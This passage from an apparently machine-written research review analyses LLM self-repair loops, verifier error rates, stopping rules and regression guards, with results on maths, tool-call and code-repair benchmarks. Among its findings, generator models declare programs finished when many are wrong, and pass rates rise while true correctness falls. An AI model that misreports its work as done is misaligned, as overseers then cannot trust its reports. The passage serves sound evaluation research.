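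The loop loses most of the detail in a task-specific checklist when it reduces the checklist to one number. When used to rank five programs, the task-specific checklist did barely better than the fixed one, at 69 versus 68 percent. On three OpenAI models, the researchers tried a finer score, computed from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible grade, but selection still reached only 76 to 78 percent.

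They also replaced the language-model verifier with an ordinary program that checks the format of the code and whether each call fits its documented signature. In the repair loop, this checker raised the OpenAI models' success rates from 64–67 percent to 70–73 percent. When it chose among five programs, success rates fell to 54–57 percent, lower than with a single attempt. The checker could not detect when a program with correctly formed calls used the wrong tools in the wrong order.

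### Stopping at the top score

A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match the chance of success, so that programs scoring 8 out of 10 are correct about 80 percent of the time. Gemma's verifier was poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale, but 87 percent of the programs it scored 10 were correct. That is enough for a stopping rule that accepts only programs scoring 10. Programs scoring 6 and 8 both go back for repair, so it makes little difference if the 6 is the better one.

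The reliability of a top score depends on the candidates as well as the verifier. Of the programs that scored 10, 87 percent were correct when they came from the loop, but only 77 percent were correct when they were drawn independently and scored by the same verifier. The researchers suggest that repairs explain the gap, because they shape a program to meet each item on the checklist.

The patience rule uses scores below the maximum, and so does the final selection when no program reaches 10, so the researchers overstate their case when they write that no decision depends on those scores. Few tasks are affected, however, because about 90 percent or more stopped within two rounds on every model. Patience cannot end the loop before round 3, so those tasks must have stopped because a program scored 10.

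The stopping figures also give a minimum rate of false acceptances. With Sonnet, 99 percent of tasks stopped within two rounds, but the loop solved only 88 percent, so at least 11 percent of all tasks ended with a program that scored a full 10 but gave a wrong answer. The minimum is 12 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for GPT-4.1. With Sonnet, an agent that spent money whenever a program scored 10 would do so mistakenly on roughly one task in nine.

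False rejections also seem to have been common, at least for two models. Sonnet and Qwen never stopped after the first round, although Sonnet solves 74 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. Its verifier probably rejected many first programs that were already correct. The extra round cost money, but the loop still reached 88 percent, so most of those programs must have remained correct after an unnecessary repair.

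### Running the best program or the last one

None of the appendices compares running the highest-scoring program with running the last one. The difference would probably be small on these tasks. When the loop stops at a score of 10, the last program is also the highest-scoring one, so the two choices can differ only on tasks where no program reaches 10. Those make up at most about 10 percent of tasks with the OpenAI models and 1 percent with Sonnet.

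The closest evidence comes from a comparison of round limits, which the researchers calculated from saved runs. With the model o3-mini, success on trade calculations fell when the limit rose above two rounds. If the researchers applied the usual rule of keeping the best-scoring program, a later, wrong program must sometimes have scored higher than an earlier, correct one and replaced it.

### When the checklist is wrong

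The researchers expected no gain on API-Bank, a benchmark where most tasks require only the next tool call in a conversation, because there are few links between tools to check. The four OpenAI models' scores fell slightly, from 72 percent in a single attempt to between 68 and 70 percent with the loop.

They examined 62 cases in which the loop had replaced a correct call with an incorrect one. In 69 percent of them, it had switched to the wrong tool. In 17 cases, the conversation had earlier involved changing a registration, but the user now wanted to cancel one. The model first called the right tool, but the checklist listed the tool for changes, so the verifier failed the correct call and the repair introduced the wrong one. The fixed checklist, which names no particular tools, avoided 50 to 91 percent of these errors, depending on the model.

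A checklist built from documentation also repeats the documentation's mistakes. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o by altering the tool documentation it could read but not the tools themselves.

| Documentation | Single attempt | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Names of all inputs replaced with arg0, arg1 and so on | 60.0% | 42.1% |

When the documentation gave the wrong names, the loop did far worse than a single attempt. GPT-4o could often guess the correct usage anyway, but the checklist turned the wrong names into requirements, so the verifier rejected correct calls and the generator replaced them with incorrect ones. When the researchers instead cut between a quarter and three quarters of each tool's description but kept the signature, single-attempt success fell to between 35 and 38 percent, and the loop still did better.

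Repairs can also break a program's links to code that ran earlier. In AppWorld, a test environment in which an agent runs up to eight blocks of code in turn, each block can use variables that earlier blocks created. The loop rewrote blocks without information about those variables, and its repairs sometimes renamed or dropped them. It introduced about twice as many execution failures as it fixed and did worse than the baseline. The researchers then gave the model a list of the existing variables and added a regression guard that rejects any revision using an undefined name. This rule is easy to check with ordinary code, and it eliminated that error.

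### A verifier from another provider

In the main experiments, the same model wrote the checklist and the programs and assigned the scores, so it could fail to notice when it had misunderstood the task. The researchers tested whether the gains depended on this arrangement by using GPT-4.1 as the generator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier and checklist writer.

Success averaged 86.1 percent over three trials, compared with 85.2 percent over ten trials when GPT-4.1 did everything. The difference is well within the variation between trials, so the loop does not need a shared model to work. The similar averages are also evidence, though weaker, that sharing a model does no harm. The researchers tried only one pairing and caution that other pairs might show correlated errors that this one did not. Changing providers would not fix the documentation problem either, because both verifiers assume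 the tool descriptions are correct.

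## Repairs that break correct answers, and when to stop

When altered documentation made the checklist in RubricRefine wrong, the loop replaced correct tool calls with wrong ones. Many self-review loops also replaced correct maths answers with wrong ones. Whether a round of repair raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often it fixes wrong candidates, how often it breaks correct ones, and how many are correct to begin with.

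### The break-even point

Call the share of correct candidates Q, the repair rate α and the damage rate β. If the loop repairs every candidate, a fraction 1 − β of the correct ones stay correct and a fraction α of the incorrect ones become correct:

Q(next) = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Subtracting Q from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − Q)α − Qβ. The change is zero at the break-even point, Q = α/(α + β). A round of repair raises accuracy when Q is below this point and lowers it when Q is above.

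Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so the break-even point is 0.75. If 60 of 100 candidates are correct, one round fixes 12 and breaks 6, and accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.66. If 90 are correct, the round fixes 3 and breaks 9, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The same repair step can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one.

Two models in Zhang's survey show this with real counts. Both revised their answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions once.

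| Model | First answers correct | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Break-even point | Revised answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 85.8% | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 86.5% | 88.2% |

Llama fixed a much larger share of its wrong answers than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to fix and broke correct ones almost four times as often.

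The condition is harder to meet for more accurate models. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes it as α > β × Q/(1 − Q), where α is the repair rate, β is the damage rate and Q is the model's accuracy before revision. The multiplier Q/(1 − Q) is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5 percent, means that revision lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

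Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied the same condition to seven models, including some much stronger ones. Accuracy held steady or rose only where the damage rate was below 0.5 percent. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change it for o4-mini, and lowered it for GPT-5.

Measuring how often repair breaks correct answers and how often it fixes wrong ones requires a record of each answer before and after the repair. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 correct out of 200 after revision. Reitich points out that revision could have broken 8 correct answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 wrong ones.

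The rates also depend on the combination of prompts, models and tasks. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 wrong answers and broke 114 correct ones. When Mistral read Llama's, it fixed 263 and broke 10.

The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang tried five revision prompts on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, while prompts that pushed harder for a change added more broken answers than fixed ones. Liu and Meng found that telling GPT-4o-mini to verify before revising cut its damage rate from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

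### Four error rates

The equation above describes a loop that repairs everything. A verifier allows the loop to leave some candidates alone, but it makes errors of its own. Wu and colleagues, whose margin rule for noisy verifiers is one of the regression guards described earlier, therefore use four rates: the repair rate, the damage rate, the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate. They summarise the verifier's quality in one number, its discrimination J:

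J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A J of 0 means the verifier passes correct and incorrect candidates equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. In the main experiment, the verifier passed 36.4 percent of incorrect candidates and failed 17.7 percent of correct ones, for a J of 0.46.

If the loop repairs only the candidates that fail, it can fix only the incorrect ones that the verifier catches, and break only the correct ones that the verifier wrongly rejects. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives this accounting for a system that corrects factual claims. In the notation used here, the change in accuracy is

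(1 − Q) × (1 − false-acceptance rate) × α − Q × false-rejection rate × β

When J is above zero, the verifier flags incorrect candidates at a higher rate than correct ones, which raises the break-even point. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 as before, adding a verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false-rejection rate of 0.2 raises the break-even point from 0.75 to 0.91. Accuracy that starts at 0.90 then rises to 0.903 instead of falling to 0.84.

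Detecting errors does not improve an output unless the loop can also repair them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* notes that a model asked to redo a claim about an obscure substance it never learned has a repair rate near zero unless the loop supplies the correct value.

### How the pass rate can rise while correctness falls

If the verifier checks every candidate once, the share that pass is the false-acceptance rate plus Q × J. As long as the verifier's error rates stay the same and J is positive, this share falls when true correctness falls. But many loops keep any candidate that passes and repair only the rest, so the number of tasks with an accepted answer can't fall, even if the repairs make the answers worse.

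Suppose such a loop starts with 1,000 tasks and 700 correct answers. Its verifier has the error rates from the main experiment, and its repairs have the rates measured there, α = 0.320 and β = 0.786. These repairs are very destructive, for a reason explained below.

- The first check accepts 576 correct answers and 109 incorrect ones, a total of 685.
- The loop repairs the other 315. Before the repair, 124 of them were correct, and afterwards only 88 are.
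- The second check accepts 155 of the repaired answers, which brings the total to 840.

The pass rate rose from 68.5 to 84 percent, while true correctness fell from 70 to 66.4 percent. A user who saw only the pass rate would conclude that the loop was working.

This calculation assumes the same repair and damage rates for accepted and rejected candidates. The raw records also show the danger, since a repair turned a correct candidate into an incorrect one in 55 percent of 500 tasks. Of those damaging repairs, 24 percent won a majority of the verifier's votes.

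### From votes to a decision

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop (verify, repair, repeat), estimates how likely it is that the current candidate is correct and requests a repair only if the expected gain is positive. The estimate, a belief b between 0 and 1, starts at the share of first answers that were correct on a set of labelled examples.

The verifier then judges the candidate eight times. Each vote changes the odds, b/(1 − b), that the candidate is correct. A pass multiplies the odds by the chance that a correct candidate passes, divided by the chance that an incorrect one does. With the rates from the main experiment, that is 0.823/0.364, or 2.26. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.177/0.636, or 0.28.

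The expected gain from a repair is (1 − b)α − bβ, as before but with the belief b in place of Q. The loop therefore repairs the candidate if b is below α/(α + β) and otherwise stops and returns it. After a repair, the first equation in this section gives the new starting belief, and the verifier votes again. A designer can also require the gain to exceed a minimum that reflects the resources a round uses, but the researchers set this minimum to zero.

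One of their recorded cases shows how this works and how it can fail. A grade-school maths problem involves a charge for every 10 minutes over 150 minutes, and the first answer, 75 dollars, is correct. The starting belief that the answer is correct is 0.70, or odds of 2.33. The verifier passes the answer four times and fails it four times, which lowers the odds to 0.37 and the belief to 0.27. This is below the break-even point of 0.289 for these rates, so the rule calls for repairing the correct answer.

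The repair model has a faulty copy of the problem, in which the charge applies every 17 minutes, and its new answer is 40 dollars. Before any votes, the belief that this answer is correct is 0.29, but six of eight votes are passes, which raises it to 0.81. The loop stops and delivers the wrong answer.

If the first answer had received five passes, the belief would have been 0.75 and the loop would have kept the answer. With these rates, the first decision is therefore the same as a simple majority vote. Accuracy in this experiment was accordingly similar, at 69.0 percent for majority voting and 69.4 percent for the belief rule using the true error rates.

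VRR-Stop itself did better, at 72.2 percent, using estimated rates. It estimates the verifier's two error rates from the pattern of votes, without correctness labels, by assuming that one group of candidates passes often and another passes less often. It estimates the repair and damage rates from at most 300 labelled pairs, each consisting of a candidate before and after repair.

The inferred false-acceptance rate was 19 points too low. If the other estimates were accurate, that error would have raised the belief that an answer was correct after four passes from 0.27 to about 0.71, so the loop would have kept such answers instead of repairing them. Repairing less worked better in this experiment. When the researchers estimated the verifier's error rates from labelled answers instead, accuracy was 69.0 percent, so the advantage over majority voting probably came from a lucky estimation error.

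### Replacing the incumbent only by a clear margin

The researchers' second method, VRR-Guard, needs no estimates of the error rates. It stores the incumbent with its number of passes and replaces the incumbent only if a new candidate gets at least δ more passes, where δ is a margin set in advance. The researchers use eight votes and a margin of 5.

They also prove a limit on the worst kind of replacement, in which an incorrect candidate displaces a correct incumbent. With M votes on each candidate, its probability in one round is at most

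exp(−(MJ + δ)² / (2M))

For 8 votes, a margin of 5 and a J of 0.46, MJ is 3.68 and the sum in brackets is 8.68. Its square, 75.3, divided by 16 is 4.71, so the bound is exp(−4.71), or 0.9 percent per round. Over five rounds, the probability is at most five times that, or 4.5 percent. With no margin, the bound for a single round would be 43 percent. These bounds are loose, and the exact probability with a margin of 5 is about six in a million per round.

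Both figures assume that the votes on a candidate are independent once its correctness is known. Wu and colleagues' data suggest that they are not fully independent. If each vote independently had a 36.4 percent chance of passing an incorrect candidate, about 12 percent of incorrect candidates would win a majority of eight votes, but 24 percent of the damaging repairs did.

In the extreme case, all eight votes on a candidate would agree. The guard would then replace the correct incumbent with the incorrect candidate whenever the verifier rejected the incumbent and accepted the candidate. The probability of this is 0.177 × 0.364, or 6.4 percent, which is seven times the supposed maximum.

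With a margin of 5 out of 8, the guard can replace the first answer only if the verifier passed it three times or fewer. To replace an incumbent with four passes, a candidate would need nine, which is more than the eight available. In the experiments, the researchers applied the guard to saved runs that had already gone through all five repairs. A practical version could avoid most of that computation by stopping as soon as the incumbent has four passes.

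### Results with normal and altered prompts

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on grade-school maths, competition maths, short programs and tool calls. The generators were small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and in most runs the same model also acted as the verifier.

In the stress runs, the model making the repairs received a copy of the problem with a changed number or condition, as with the 17-minute charge. The verifier and the final marking used the original problem. The table gives true correctness in the seven settings where the researchers compared both methods.

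| Generator and task | No repair | Five forced rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, school maths, normal prompts | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, school maths, altered prompts | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths, altered prompts | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, school maths, altered prompts | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
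| Llama-3-8B, school maths, altered prompts | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition maths | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tool calls | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The researchers emphasise that VRR-Stop beat five forced rounds by 60.6 points in the second setting. Its gain over leaving the first answers alone, a much tougher comparison, was 2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so it could be due to chance. Each method beat leaving the first answers alone in only two of the seven settings.

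In the four stress runs, which used altered prompts, the first repair broke between 79 and 94 percent of correct answers, compared with 2 percent under normal prompts. The experiments therefore test whether a stopping method can limit the harm once repairs have become destructive, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use. Repairs can also become destructive without deliberate interference, as they did when the loop described by Gao and colleagues supplied an outdated failure report.

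Under normal prompts, five forced rounds scored 87.5 percent, 6.5 points more than the guard, because the repairs rarely broke correct answers and the guard rejected many real improvements.

The researchers also chose the margin of 5 by trying every value from 0 to 8 on the same seven settings and keeping the one that worked best overall. The guard's scores are therefore somewhat inflated, and a held-out set of tasks would give a fairer estimate.

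#### A verifier that cannot tell right from wrong

The largest difference between the two methods came with Llama-3-8B, whose J was only 0.03. It passed 39 percent of correct answers and 36 percent of incorrect ones. VRR-Stop could not recover these rates from the votes, because correct and incorrect answers received almost the same votes. It estimated the false-rejection rate at 27 percent with 120 examples and 7.7 percent with 300, so more data moved the estimate further from the true rate of 60.9 percent.

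This verifier typically passes an answer about three times out of eight whether or not it is correct, so after three passes the estimated probability that the answer is correct should stay at its starting value of about 0.80. The wrong estimate implies that a correct answer passes more than nine times out of ten, so three passes look like strong evidence of an error and the probability drops to about 0.002. The loop then repairs the answer. Repair breaks correct answers 94 percent of the time, and accuracy fell to 22.3 percent.

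The guard kept accuracy at 79.3 percent in the same setting. Most of this effect came from the margin, since returning the candidate with the most votes, without a margin, scored 45 points lower. In the other settings, adding the margin changed accuracy by −4 to +8 points.

Wu and colleagues recommend switching to the guard when labelled examples show that J is close to zero. They sorted their settings by this test in advance and ran the two methods separately, so the experiments do not show how well a loop that switches automatically would perform.

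#### A strong verifier with a destructive repairer

A better verifier does not make the repairs themselves safer. In another run on grade-school maths, the verifier was a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. Its J was 0.805, but five forced rounds still reduced accuracy from 72.7 to 9.7 percent.

The design almost guarantees that result, since forced repair goes ahead whatever the verdict. The stopping rule with the true error rates did use the verdicts, so its result is more informative. It ended at 66.3 percent, 6.4 points below the score with no repair. Even a good verifier rejects some correct answers, and a destructive repairer then breaks most of them.

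### Accuracy over many rounds

Applying the first equation repeatedly gives the accuracy after each round of a loop that repairs every answer. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a starting accuracy of 0.60 rises to 0.66, 0.696 and 0.718 over three rounds, while 0.90 falls to 0.84, 0.804 and 0.782. Both sequences approach the break-even point of 0.75, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − α − β, which is 0.6 here.

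Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this behaviour before Wu and colleagues. They built on two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024): the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, which is 1 − β, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, which is α. If C is the break-even point, accuracy after t rounds is

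Q(t) = C − (1 − α − β)^t × (C − Q(0))

The researchers tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. In each round, the loop showed the model the question again with only its latest answer. They estimated the rates from a single revision, used them to predict the next rounds, and compared the predictions with five real rounds. The predicted and measured curves were close, although they judged the match from graphs. In another test, they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0 and 100 percent, and its accuracy converged to the same final level each time.

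Yang and colleagues' term for that level, "upper bound," is misleading because the level is a ceiling only for a loop that starts below it. A loop that starts above it loses accuracy, as happened in their test with a starting accuracy of 100 percent.

Their formula has no separate terms for a verifier's errors, so it can predict how accuracy changes from round to round but can't be used to decide which individual answers to leave alone. They consider one special case, in which a perfect verifier protects every correct answer, so β is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100 percent. With α = 0.3, accuracy would rise from 60 percent to 93 percent in five rounds. This assumes that every wrong answer has some chance of repair, but real tests may include questions that the model can never solve.

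*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to individual questions. For each question, small neural networks predict the two rates and the chance that the first answer is correct. If that chance is above the break-even point plus an allowance for modelling errors, the system returns the first answer unrevised. Otherwise it calculates how many rounds it needs to reach a target. With the example rates, getting from 0.60 to 0.74 takes six rounds.

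All these calculations assume that the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B. But in Wu and colleagues' run with normal prompts, the repair rate fell from 41.5 percent in the first round to 3.2 percent in the fifth. With constant rates, accuracy would have reached about 94 percent after five rounds, but it reached only 87.5 percent.

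A likely reason is that the loop fixes the easy errors first. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, 50 have a 60 percent chance of being repaired in each round and the other 50 have none. The first round fixes 30 answers, or 30 percent. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, or 17 percent, although the model is no worse at repairing any particular answer. Yang and colleagues' loop may have avoided this decline because asking the question again is more like a fresh attempt than a repair of specific faults.

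The constant-rate equation also overestimates accuracy in the stress run with Qwen2.5-3B. From the run's first-round rates, it predicts that accuracy will settle near 29 percent, but accuracy fell to 12 percent by the third round.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues made the repair and damage rates change abruptly. They cut off the first answers at 256 tokens, which left many unfinished and only 45 percent correct. Two rounds of repair completed the answers and raised accuracy to 87 percent. From the third round on, the repairer received altered problems, and accuracy fell to 12 percent by the sixth. Stopping every task after round two would have kept accuracy at 87 percent, but VRR-Stop ended at 69 percent. It had estimated the rates from the first round, when repairs were still helping.

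## Keeping the last good version in code repair

Gao and colleagues measured how far the share of runs that find a correct program can diverge from the share that still have one at the end. More rounds can lower the second share but not the first, and a user receives only the program that the loop retained.

### Three forced repairs

Their first study used 30 faulty Python functions from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, had to repair each function three times in a row, even if an earlier repair was already correct. They repeated this five times for each function with each of six kinds of test feedback, for a total of 900 runs. The model received results from one set of tests, the visible tests. A program counted as correct only if it also passed two other sets, the challenge tests and the hidden tests.

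The most detailed feedback gave the number of tests the current program passed and up to three of its failures. It produced these results:

| Repairs so far | Correct now | Correct at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

With 150 runs for each kind of feedback, 123 programs were correct and 27 were wrong after the first repair. The second repair fixed 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones. At those rates, a repair breaks more programs than it fixes when more than about 41 percent are already correct, and 82 percent were. After the third repair, 16 percent of the runs had produced a correct program earlier but no longer had one.

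When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", 70.0 percent of programs were correct after the first repair and 72.0 percent after the third, and 8 percent of runs had lost a correct program. Runs with detailed feedback produced a correct program more often, but slightly fewer of them ended with one. If the loop had kept its first correct version, 85.3 percent of programs would have been correct at the end with detailed feedback and 80.0 percent with pass/fail feedback.

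Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found that repeated bug-fixing without test feedback damaged correct programs at least as often as it repaired wrong ones. Few designers would force a loop to keep repairing a correct program, and agents that decide when to stop damage correct programs less often. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, recorded every version that coding agents produced while fixing real bugs from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from open-source projects, and tested the versions afterwards. Of the runs that reached a correct version, 61 to 96 percent kept it correct throughout, depending on the model and benchmark, and 1 to 8 percent ended with a broken one. For GPT-6 Luna, 88 percent kept it correct, 4 percent ended with a broken version, and 8 percent broke the fix and then restored it. After reaching a fix,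 the agents spent most of their steps running tests and reading code, which cannot damage it.

### Starting from identical programs

The 900 runs cannot show which kind of feedback does the most damage to working programs, because the feedback also affects which programs become correct. Suppose detailed feedback gets 90 of 100 programs correct, including many hard ones, and vague feedback gets only the 60 easiest. If more of the 90 then break, the cause could be the harder tasks rather than the feedback.

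Gao and colleagues removed this problem by saving one wrong and one correct program for each task before they assigned any feedback, so every kind of feedback was tested on the same programs. In each run, the model made a single repair and could return the program unchanged. The researchers had both programs for 27 of the 30 tasks, and five runs per task gave 135 runs for each kind of feedback. They did this first with the 7-billion-parameter model and then with the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

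One kind of feedback was an outdated failure report from the incorrect program, presented as a report on the correct one. Another was neutral text with the same number of characters but no information about the task or the tests, used to show the effect of a long prompt by itself. The table gives the number of correct programs, out of 135, that the repair broke.

| Feedback on a correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
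|---|---|---|
| Current verdict, pass or fail | 0 | 4 |
| Current detailed report | 5 | 4 |
| Notice that no feedback was available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated failure report | 12 | 34 |

The 14B model broke 34 programs when given outdated reports and 4 when given current ones, a difference of 22.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). Of the twelve planned comparisons, six for each model, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

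That difference does not come entirely from the report being out of date. A current report on a correct program shows that the tests passed, which is a good reason to leave the code alone. Neutral text gives no such reason, and 17 programs broke after it, half as many as after the outdated report. The 14B model changed the code in 47 percent of runs after a current report, 78 percent after neutral text and 82 percent after an outdated report. Much of the damage may therefore come from the model editing a program without being told that it works. The 12.6-point gap between outdated reports and neutral text was not significant after correction.

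More information did not always help the models repair wrong programs. The 14B model repaired 126 of 135 without feedback and 120 with the detailed current report, while the 7B model repaired 97 without feedback and 113 with the report. None of the planned comparisons on wrong programs was statistically significant.

### How an old report brings back a bug

The cipher program mentioned earlier is the clearest case of an outdated report restoring a bug. The program is meant to encrypt text by moving each letter along the alphabet. In the copy published by nuprl, a programming research group, letters are to "shift down by two multiplied to two places", and the accompanying solution moves each letter 2 × 2, or 4, places, so "hi" should become "lm".

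With "hi" as the test input, the failure unfolds like this:

1. The first program shifts letters by 12 and returns "tu". The test report lists the input "hi", the expected output "lm" and the actual output "tu".
2. A repair changes the 12 to 4. The program now returns "lm" and is correct.
3. The loop sends the model the corrected program together with the old report. The input and the expected output in the report are still right, but this program never returned "tu".
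4. The model treats the 4 as the fault and changes it back to 12.

The 7B model restored the 12 in all five runs. Gao and colleagues do not explain why it used that number, but it may have come from an old report in which the wrong output is 12 letters away from the input.

The 14B model no longer failed on the cipher. Its 34 failures were spread over 12 other tasks. On two of those tasks, it broke the correct program in all five runs with the outdated report but in at most one of five with neutral text. In at least these two tasks, the content of the outdated report seems to have done harm beyond prompting an edit.

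### The guard, step by step

Gao and colleagues designed a regression guard against these failures. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. A file's hash changes when the file changes, so the loop can use it to check which version a test report describes.

1. The loop runs the tests on the current program and stores the results with the hashes of the program and the test suite.
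2. Before it uses a report, it compares the stored hashes with those of the current program and tests. If they differ, it runs the tests again, keeps the program as it is or hands the task over. It never requests a patch based on the old report.
3. The generator must choose one of three actions: keep the program, submit a patch or escalate the problem with a reason. A reply that fits none of these leaves the program unchanged.
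4. The loop runs a separate check on any patch. If the patch fails, the loop keeps the current program or restores the last version that passed.
5. If the patch passes, it becomes the current program, and the loop saves it as the new checkpoint.
6. The loop stops when its acceptance rule approves the current program. Otherwise it continues until the budget runs out.

In the cipher example, step 2 would discard the old report because its hash belongs to the program that shifts by 12. If step 2 missed the report, step 4 should catch the damage, since a program that shifts by 12 fails the tests.

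The researchers replayed the recorded repairs to see what each part would have prevented. Across all kinds of feedback, the 7B model had broken 19 correct programs and the 14B model had broken 69. Matching hashes would have prevented the breakages that followed outdated reports, 12 for the 7B model and 34 for the 14B model. Adding the fixed set of actions would have left 2 breakages for the 7B model and 33 for the 14B model. Five of the breakages prevented by this addition were replies from the 7B model that contained only "STATUS: DONE", which the original system had treated as broken programs.

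The separate check was more effective than either, as it would have blocked all 19 breakages and 67 of the 69. But it used the challenge tests, which come from the same source as the hidden tests, and a check in ordinary use would rarely match the final standard so closely.

#### An explicit option to do nothing

Agents face a similar problem when they receive a report of a bug that a colleague has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 such reports. The agents changed the code unnecessarily in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

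Telling the agent to reproduce the fault first did not stop it from editing code that needed no fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.0 percent of cases without that instruction and 65.5 percent with it, while GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 60.5 to 47.5 percent. When the instruction also said that the agent could leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, the rates rose to 80.5 and 88.5 percent, respectively.

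The same option made agents more likely to leave the code alone when an earlier patch had not really fixed the fault. On 150 such tasks, Sonnet made this mistake in 81.3 percent of cases, up from 70.7, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6 percent, up from 77.3. An agent that chooses "keep" may have failed to notice the fault, so a loop should not treat that choice as evidence that the program is correct.

### What the guard cost

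A replay cannot show how the model would have continued after the guard rejected a patch. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the 7B model live, with and without the guard, from the saved programs for the 27 tasks. They did 540 runs in total, each with up to three steps. Both versions offered the same actions, but the unguarded one adopted every patch it could read.

| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
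|---|---|---|
| Correct programs still correct at the end | 122 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs accepted with a correct program | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Runs accepted with a wrong program | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |

The guard failed its preregistered test, which required it to reduce the number of wrong programs accepted and to lower the share of runs accepted with a correct program by less than 5 points. The first condition was almost impossible to demonstrate because there was only one wrong acceptance to prevent. The share of correct acceptances fell by 3.0 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.5 to a gain of 1.1, so the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 5.

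The benefit is uncertain too. All 13 programs that broke without the guard came from 3 of the 27 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The guard may well have lowered the number of successful repairs by rejecting useful partial ones. If a program has two faults and a patch fixes one, the patched program can still fail the check, and the guard then returns the model to the version with both faults. Without the guard, the next repair can build on the partial one. The guard probably did not lower the number by rejecting correct programs, because a program had to pass the challenge tests to count as correct. The gap of seven programs could also be due to chance.

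Whether the guard increases the number of correct programs at the end depends on how many are correct at the start. It saved 13 of 135 initially correct programs but lost repairs to 7 of 135 initially incorrect ones. At those rates, the guarded loop ends with more correct programs than the unguarded loop if more than about 35 percent are correct at the start. In the experiment half were, and the guarded loop apparently ended with 228 correct programs, compared with 222 for the unguarded loop. However, it accepted fewer correct programs, because it never declared 17 of them finished, compared with 3 in the unguarded loop.

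### Deciding when to stop

A loop that saves a good version still needs a rule for when to deliver it. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the 900 recorded runs. Each rule accepts the first version that meets its conditions and rejects the run if none does within three repairs.

| Condition for stopping | Runs accepted | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs accepted with a correct program |
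|---|---|---|---|
| The generator declares that it is done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| It also passes the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| It also passes the challenge tests instead | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

The generator almost always marked the program as finished after the first repair. Requiring programs to pass the visible tests prevented 248 of the 265 false acceptances. It also increased the number of correct programs delivered, because the loop kept repairing broken programs that it would otherwise have returned. The average number of repairs rose only from 1.03 to 1.55. These tests were reliable, but tests that a model writes itself may not be. The zero in the last row is based on only 30 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent.

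A stricter rule required approval from a 14B verifier, a pass on the challenge tests and feedback about the immediately preceding version. It accepted 38.4 percent of runs, compared with 76.9 percent without the feedback requirement. Acceptance fell by almost exactly half, and three of the six kinds of feedback were deliberately outdated or missing. The drop therefore probably reflects the study's setup more than how many runs the requirement would reject in a loop that normally supplies current feedback.

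### When two verifiers make the same mistake

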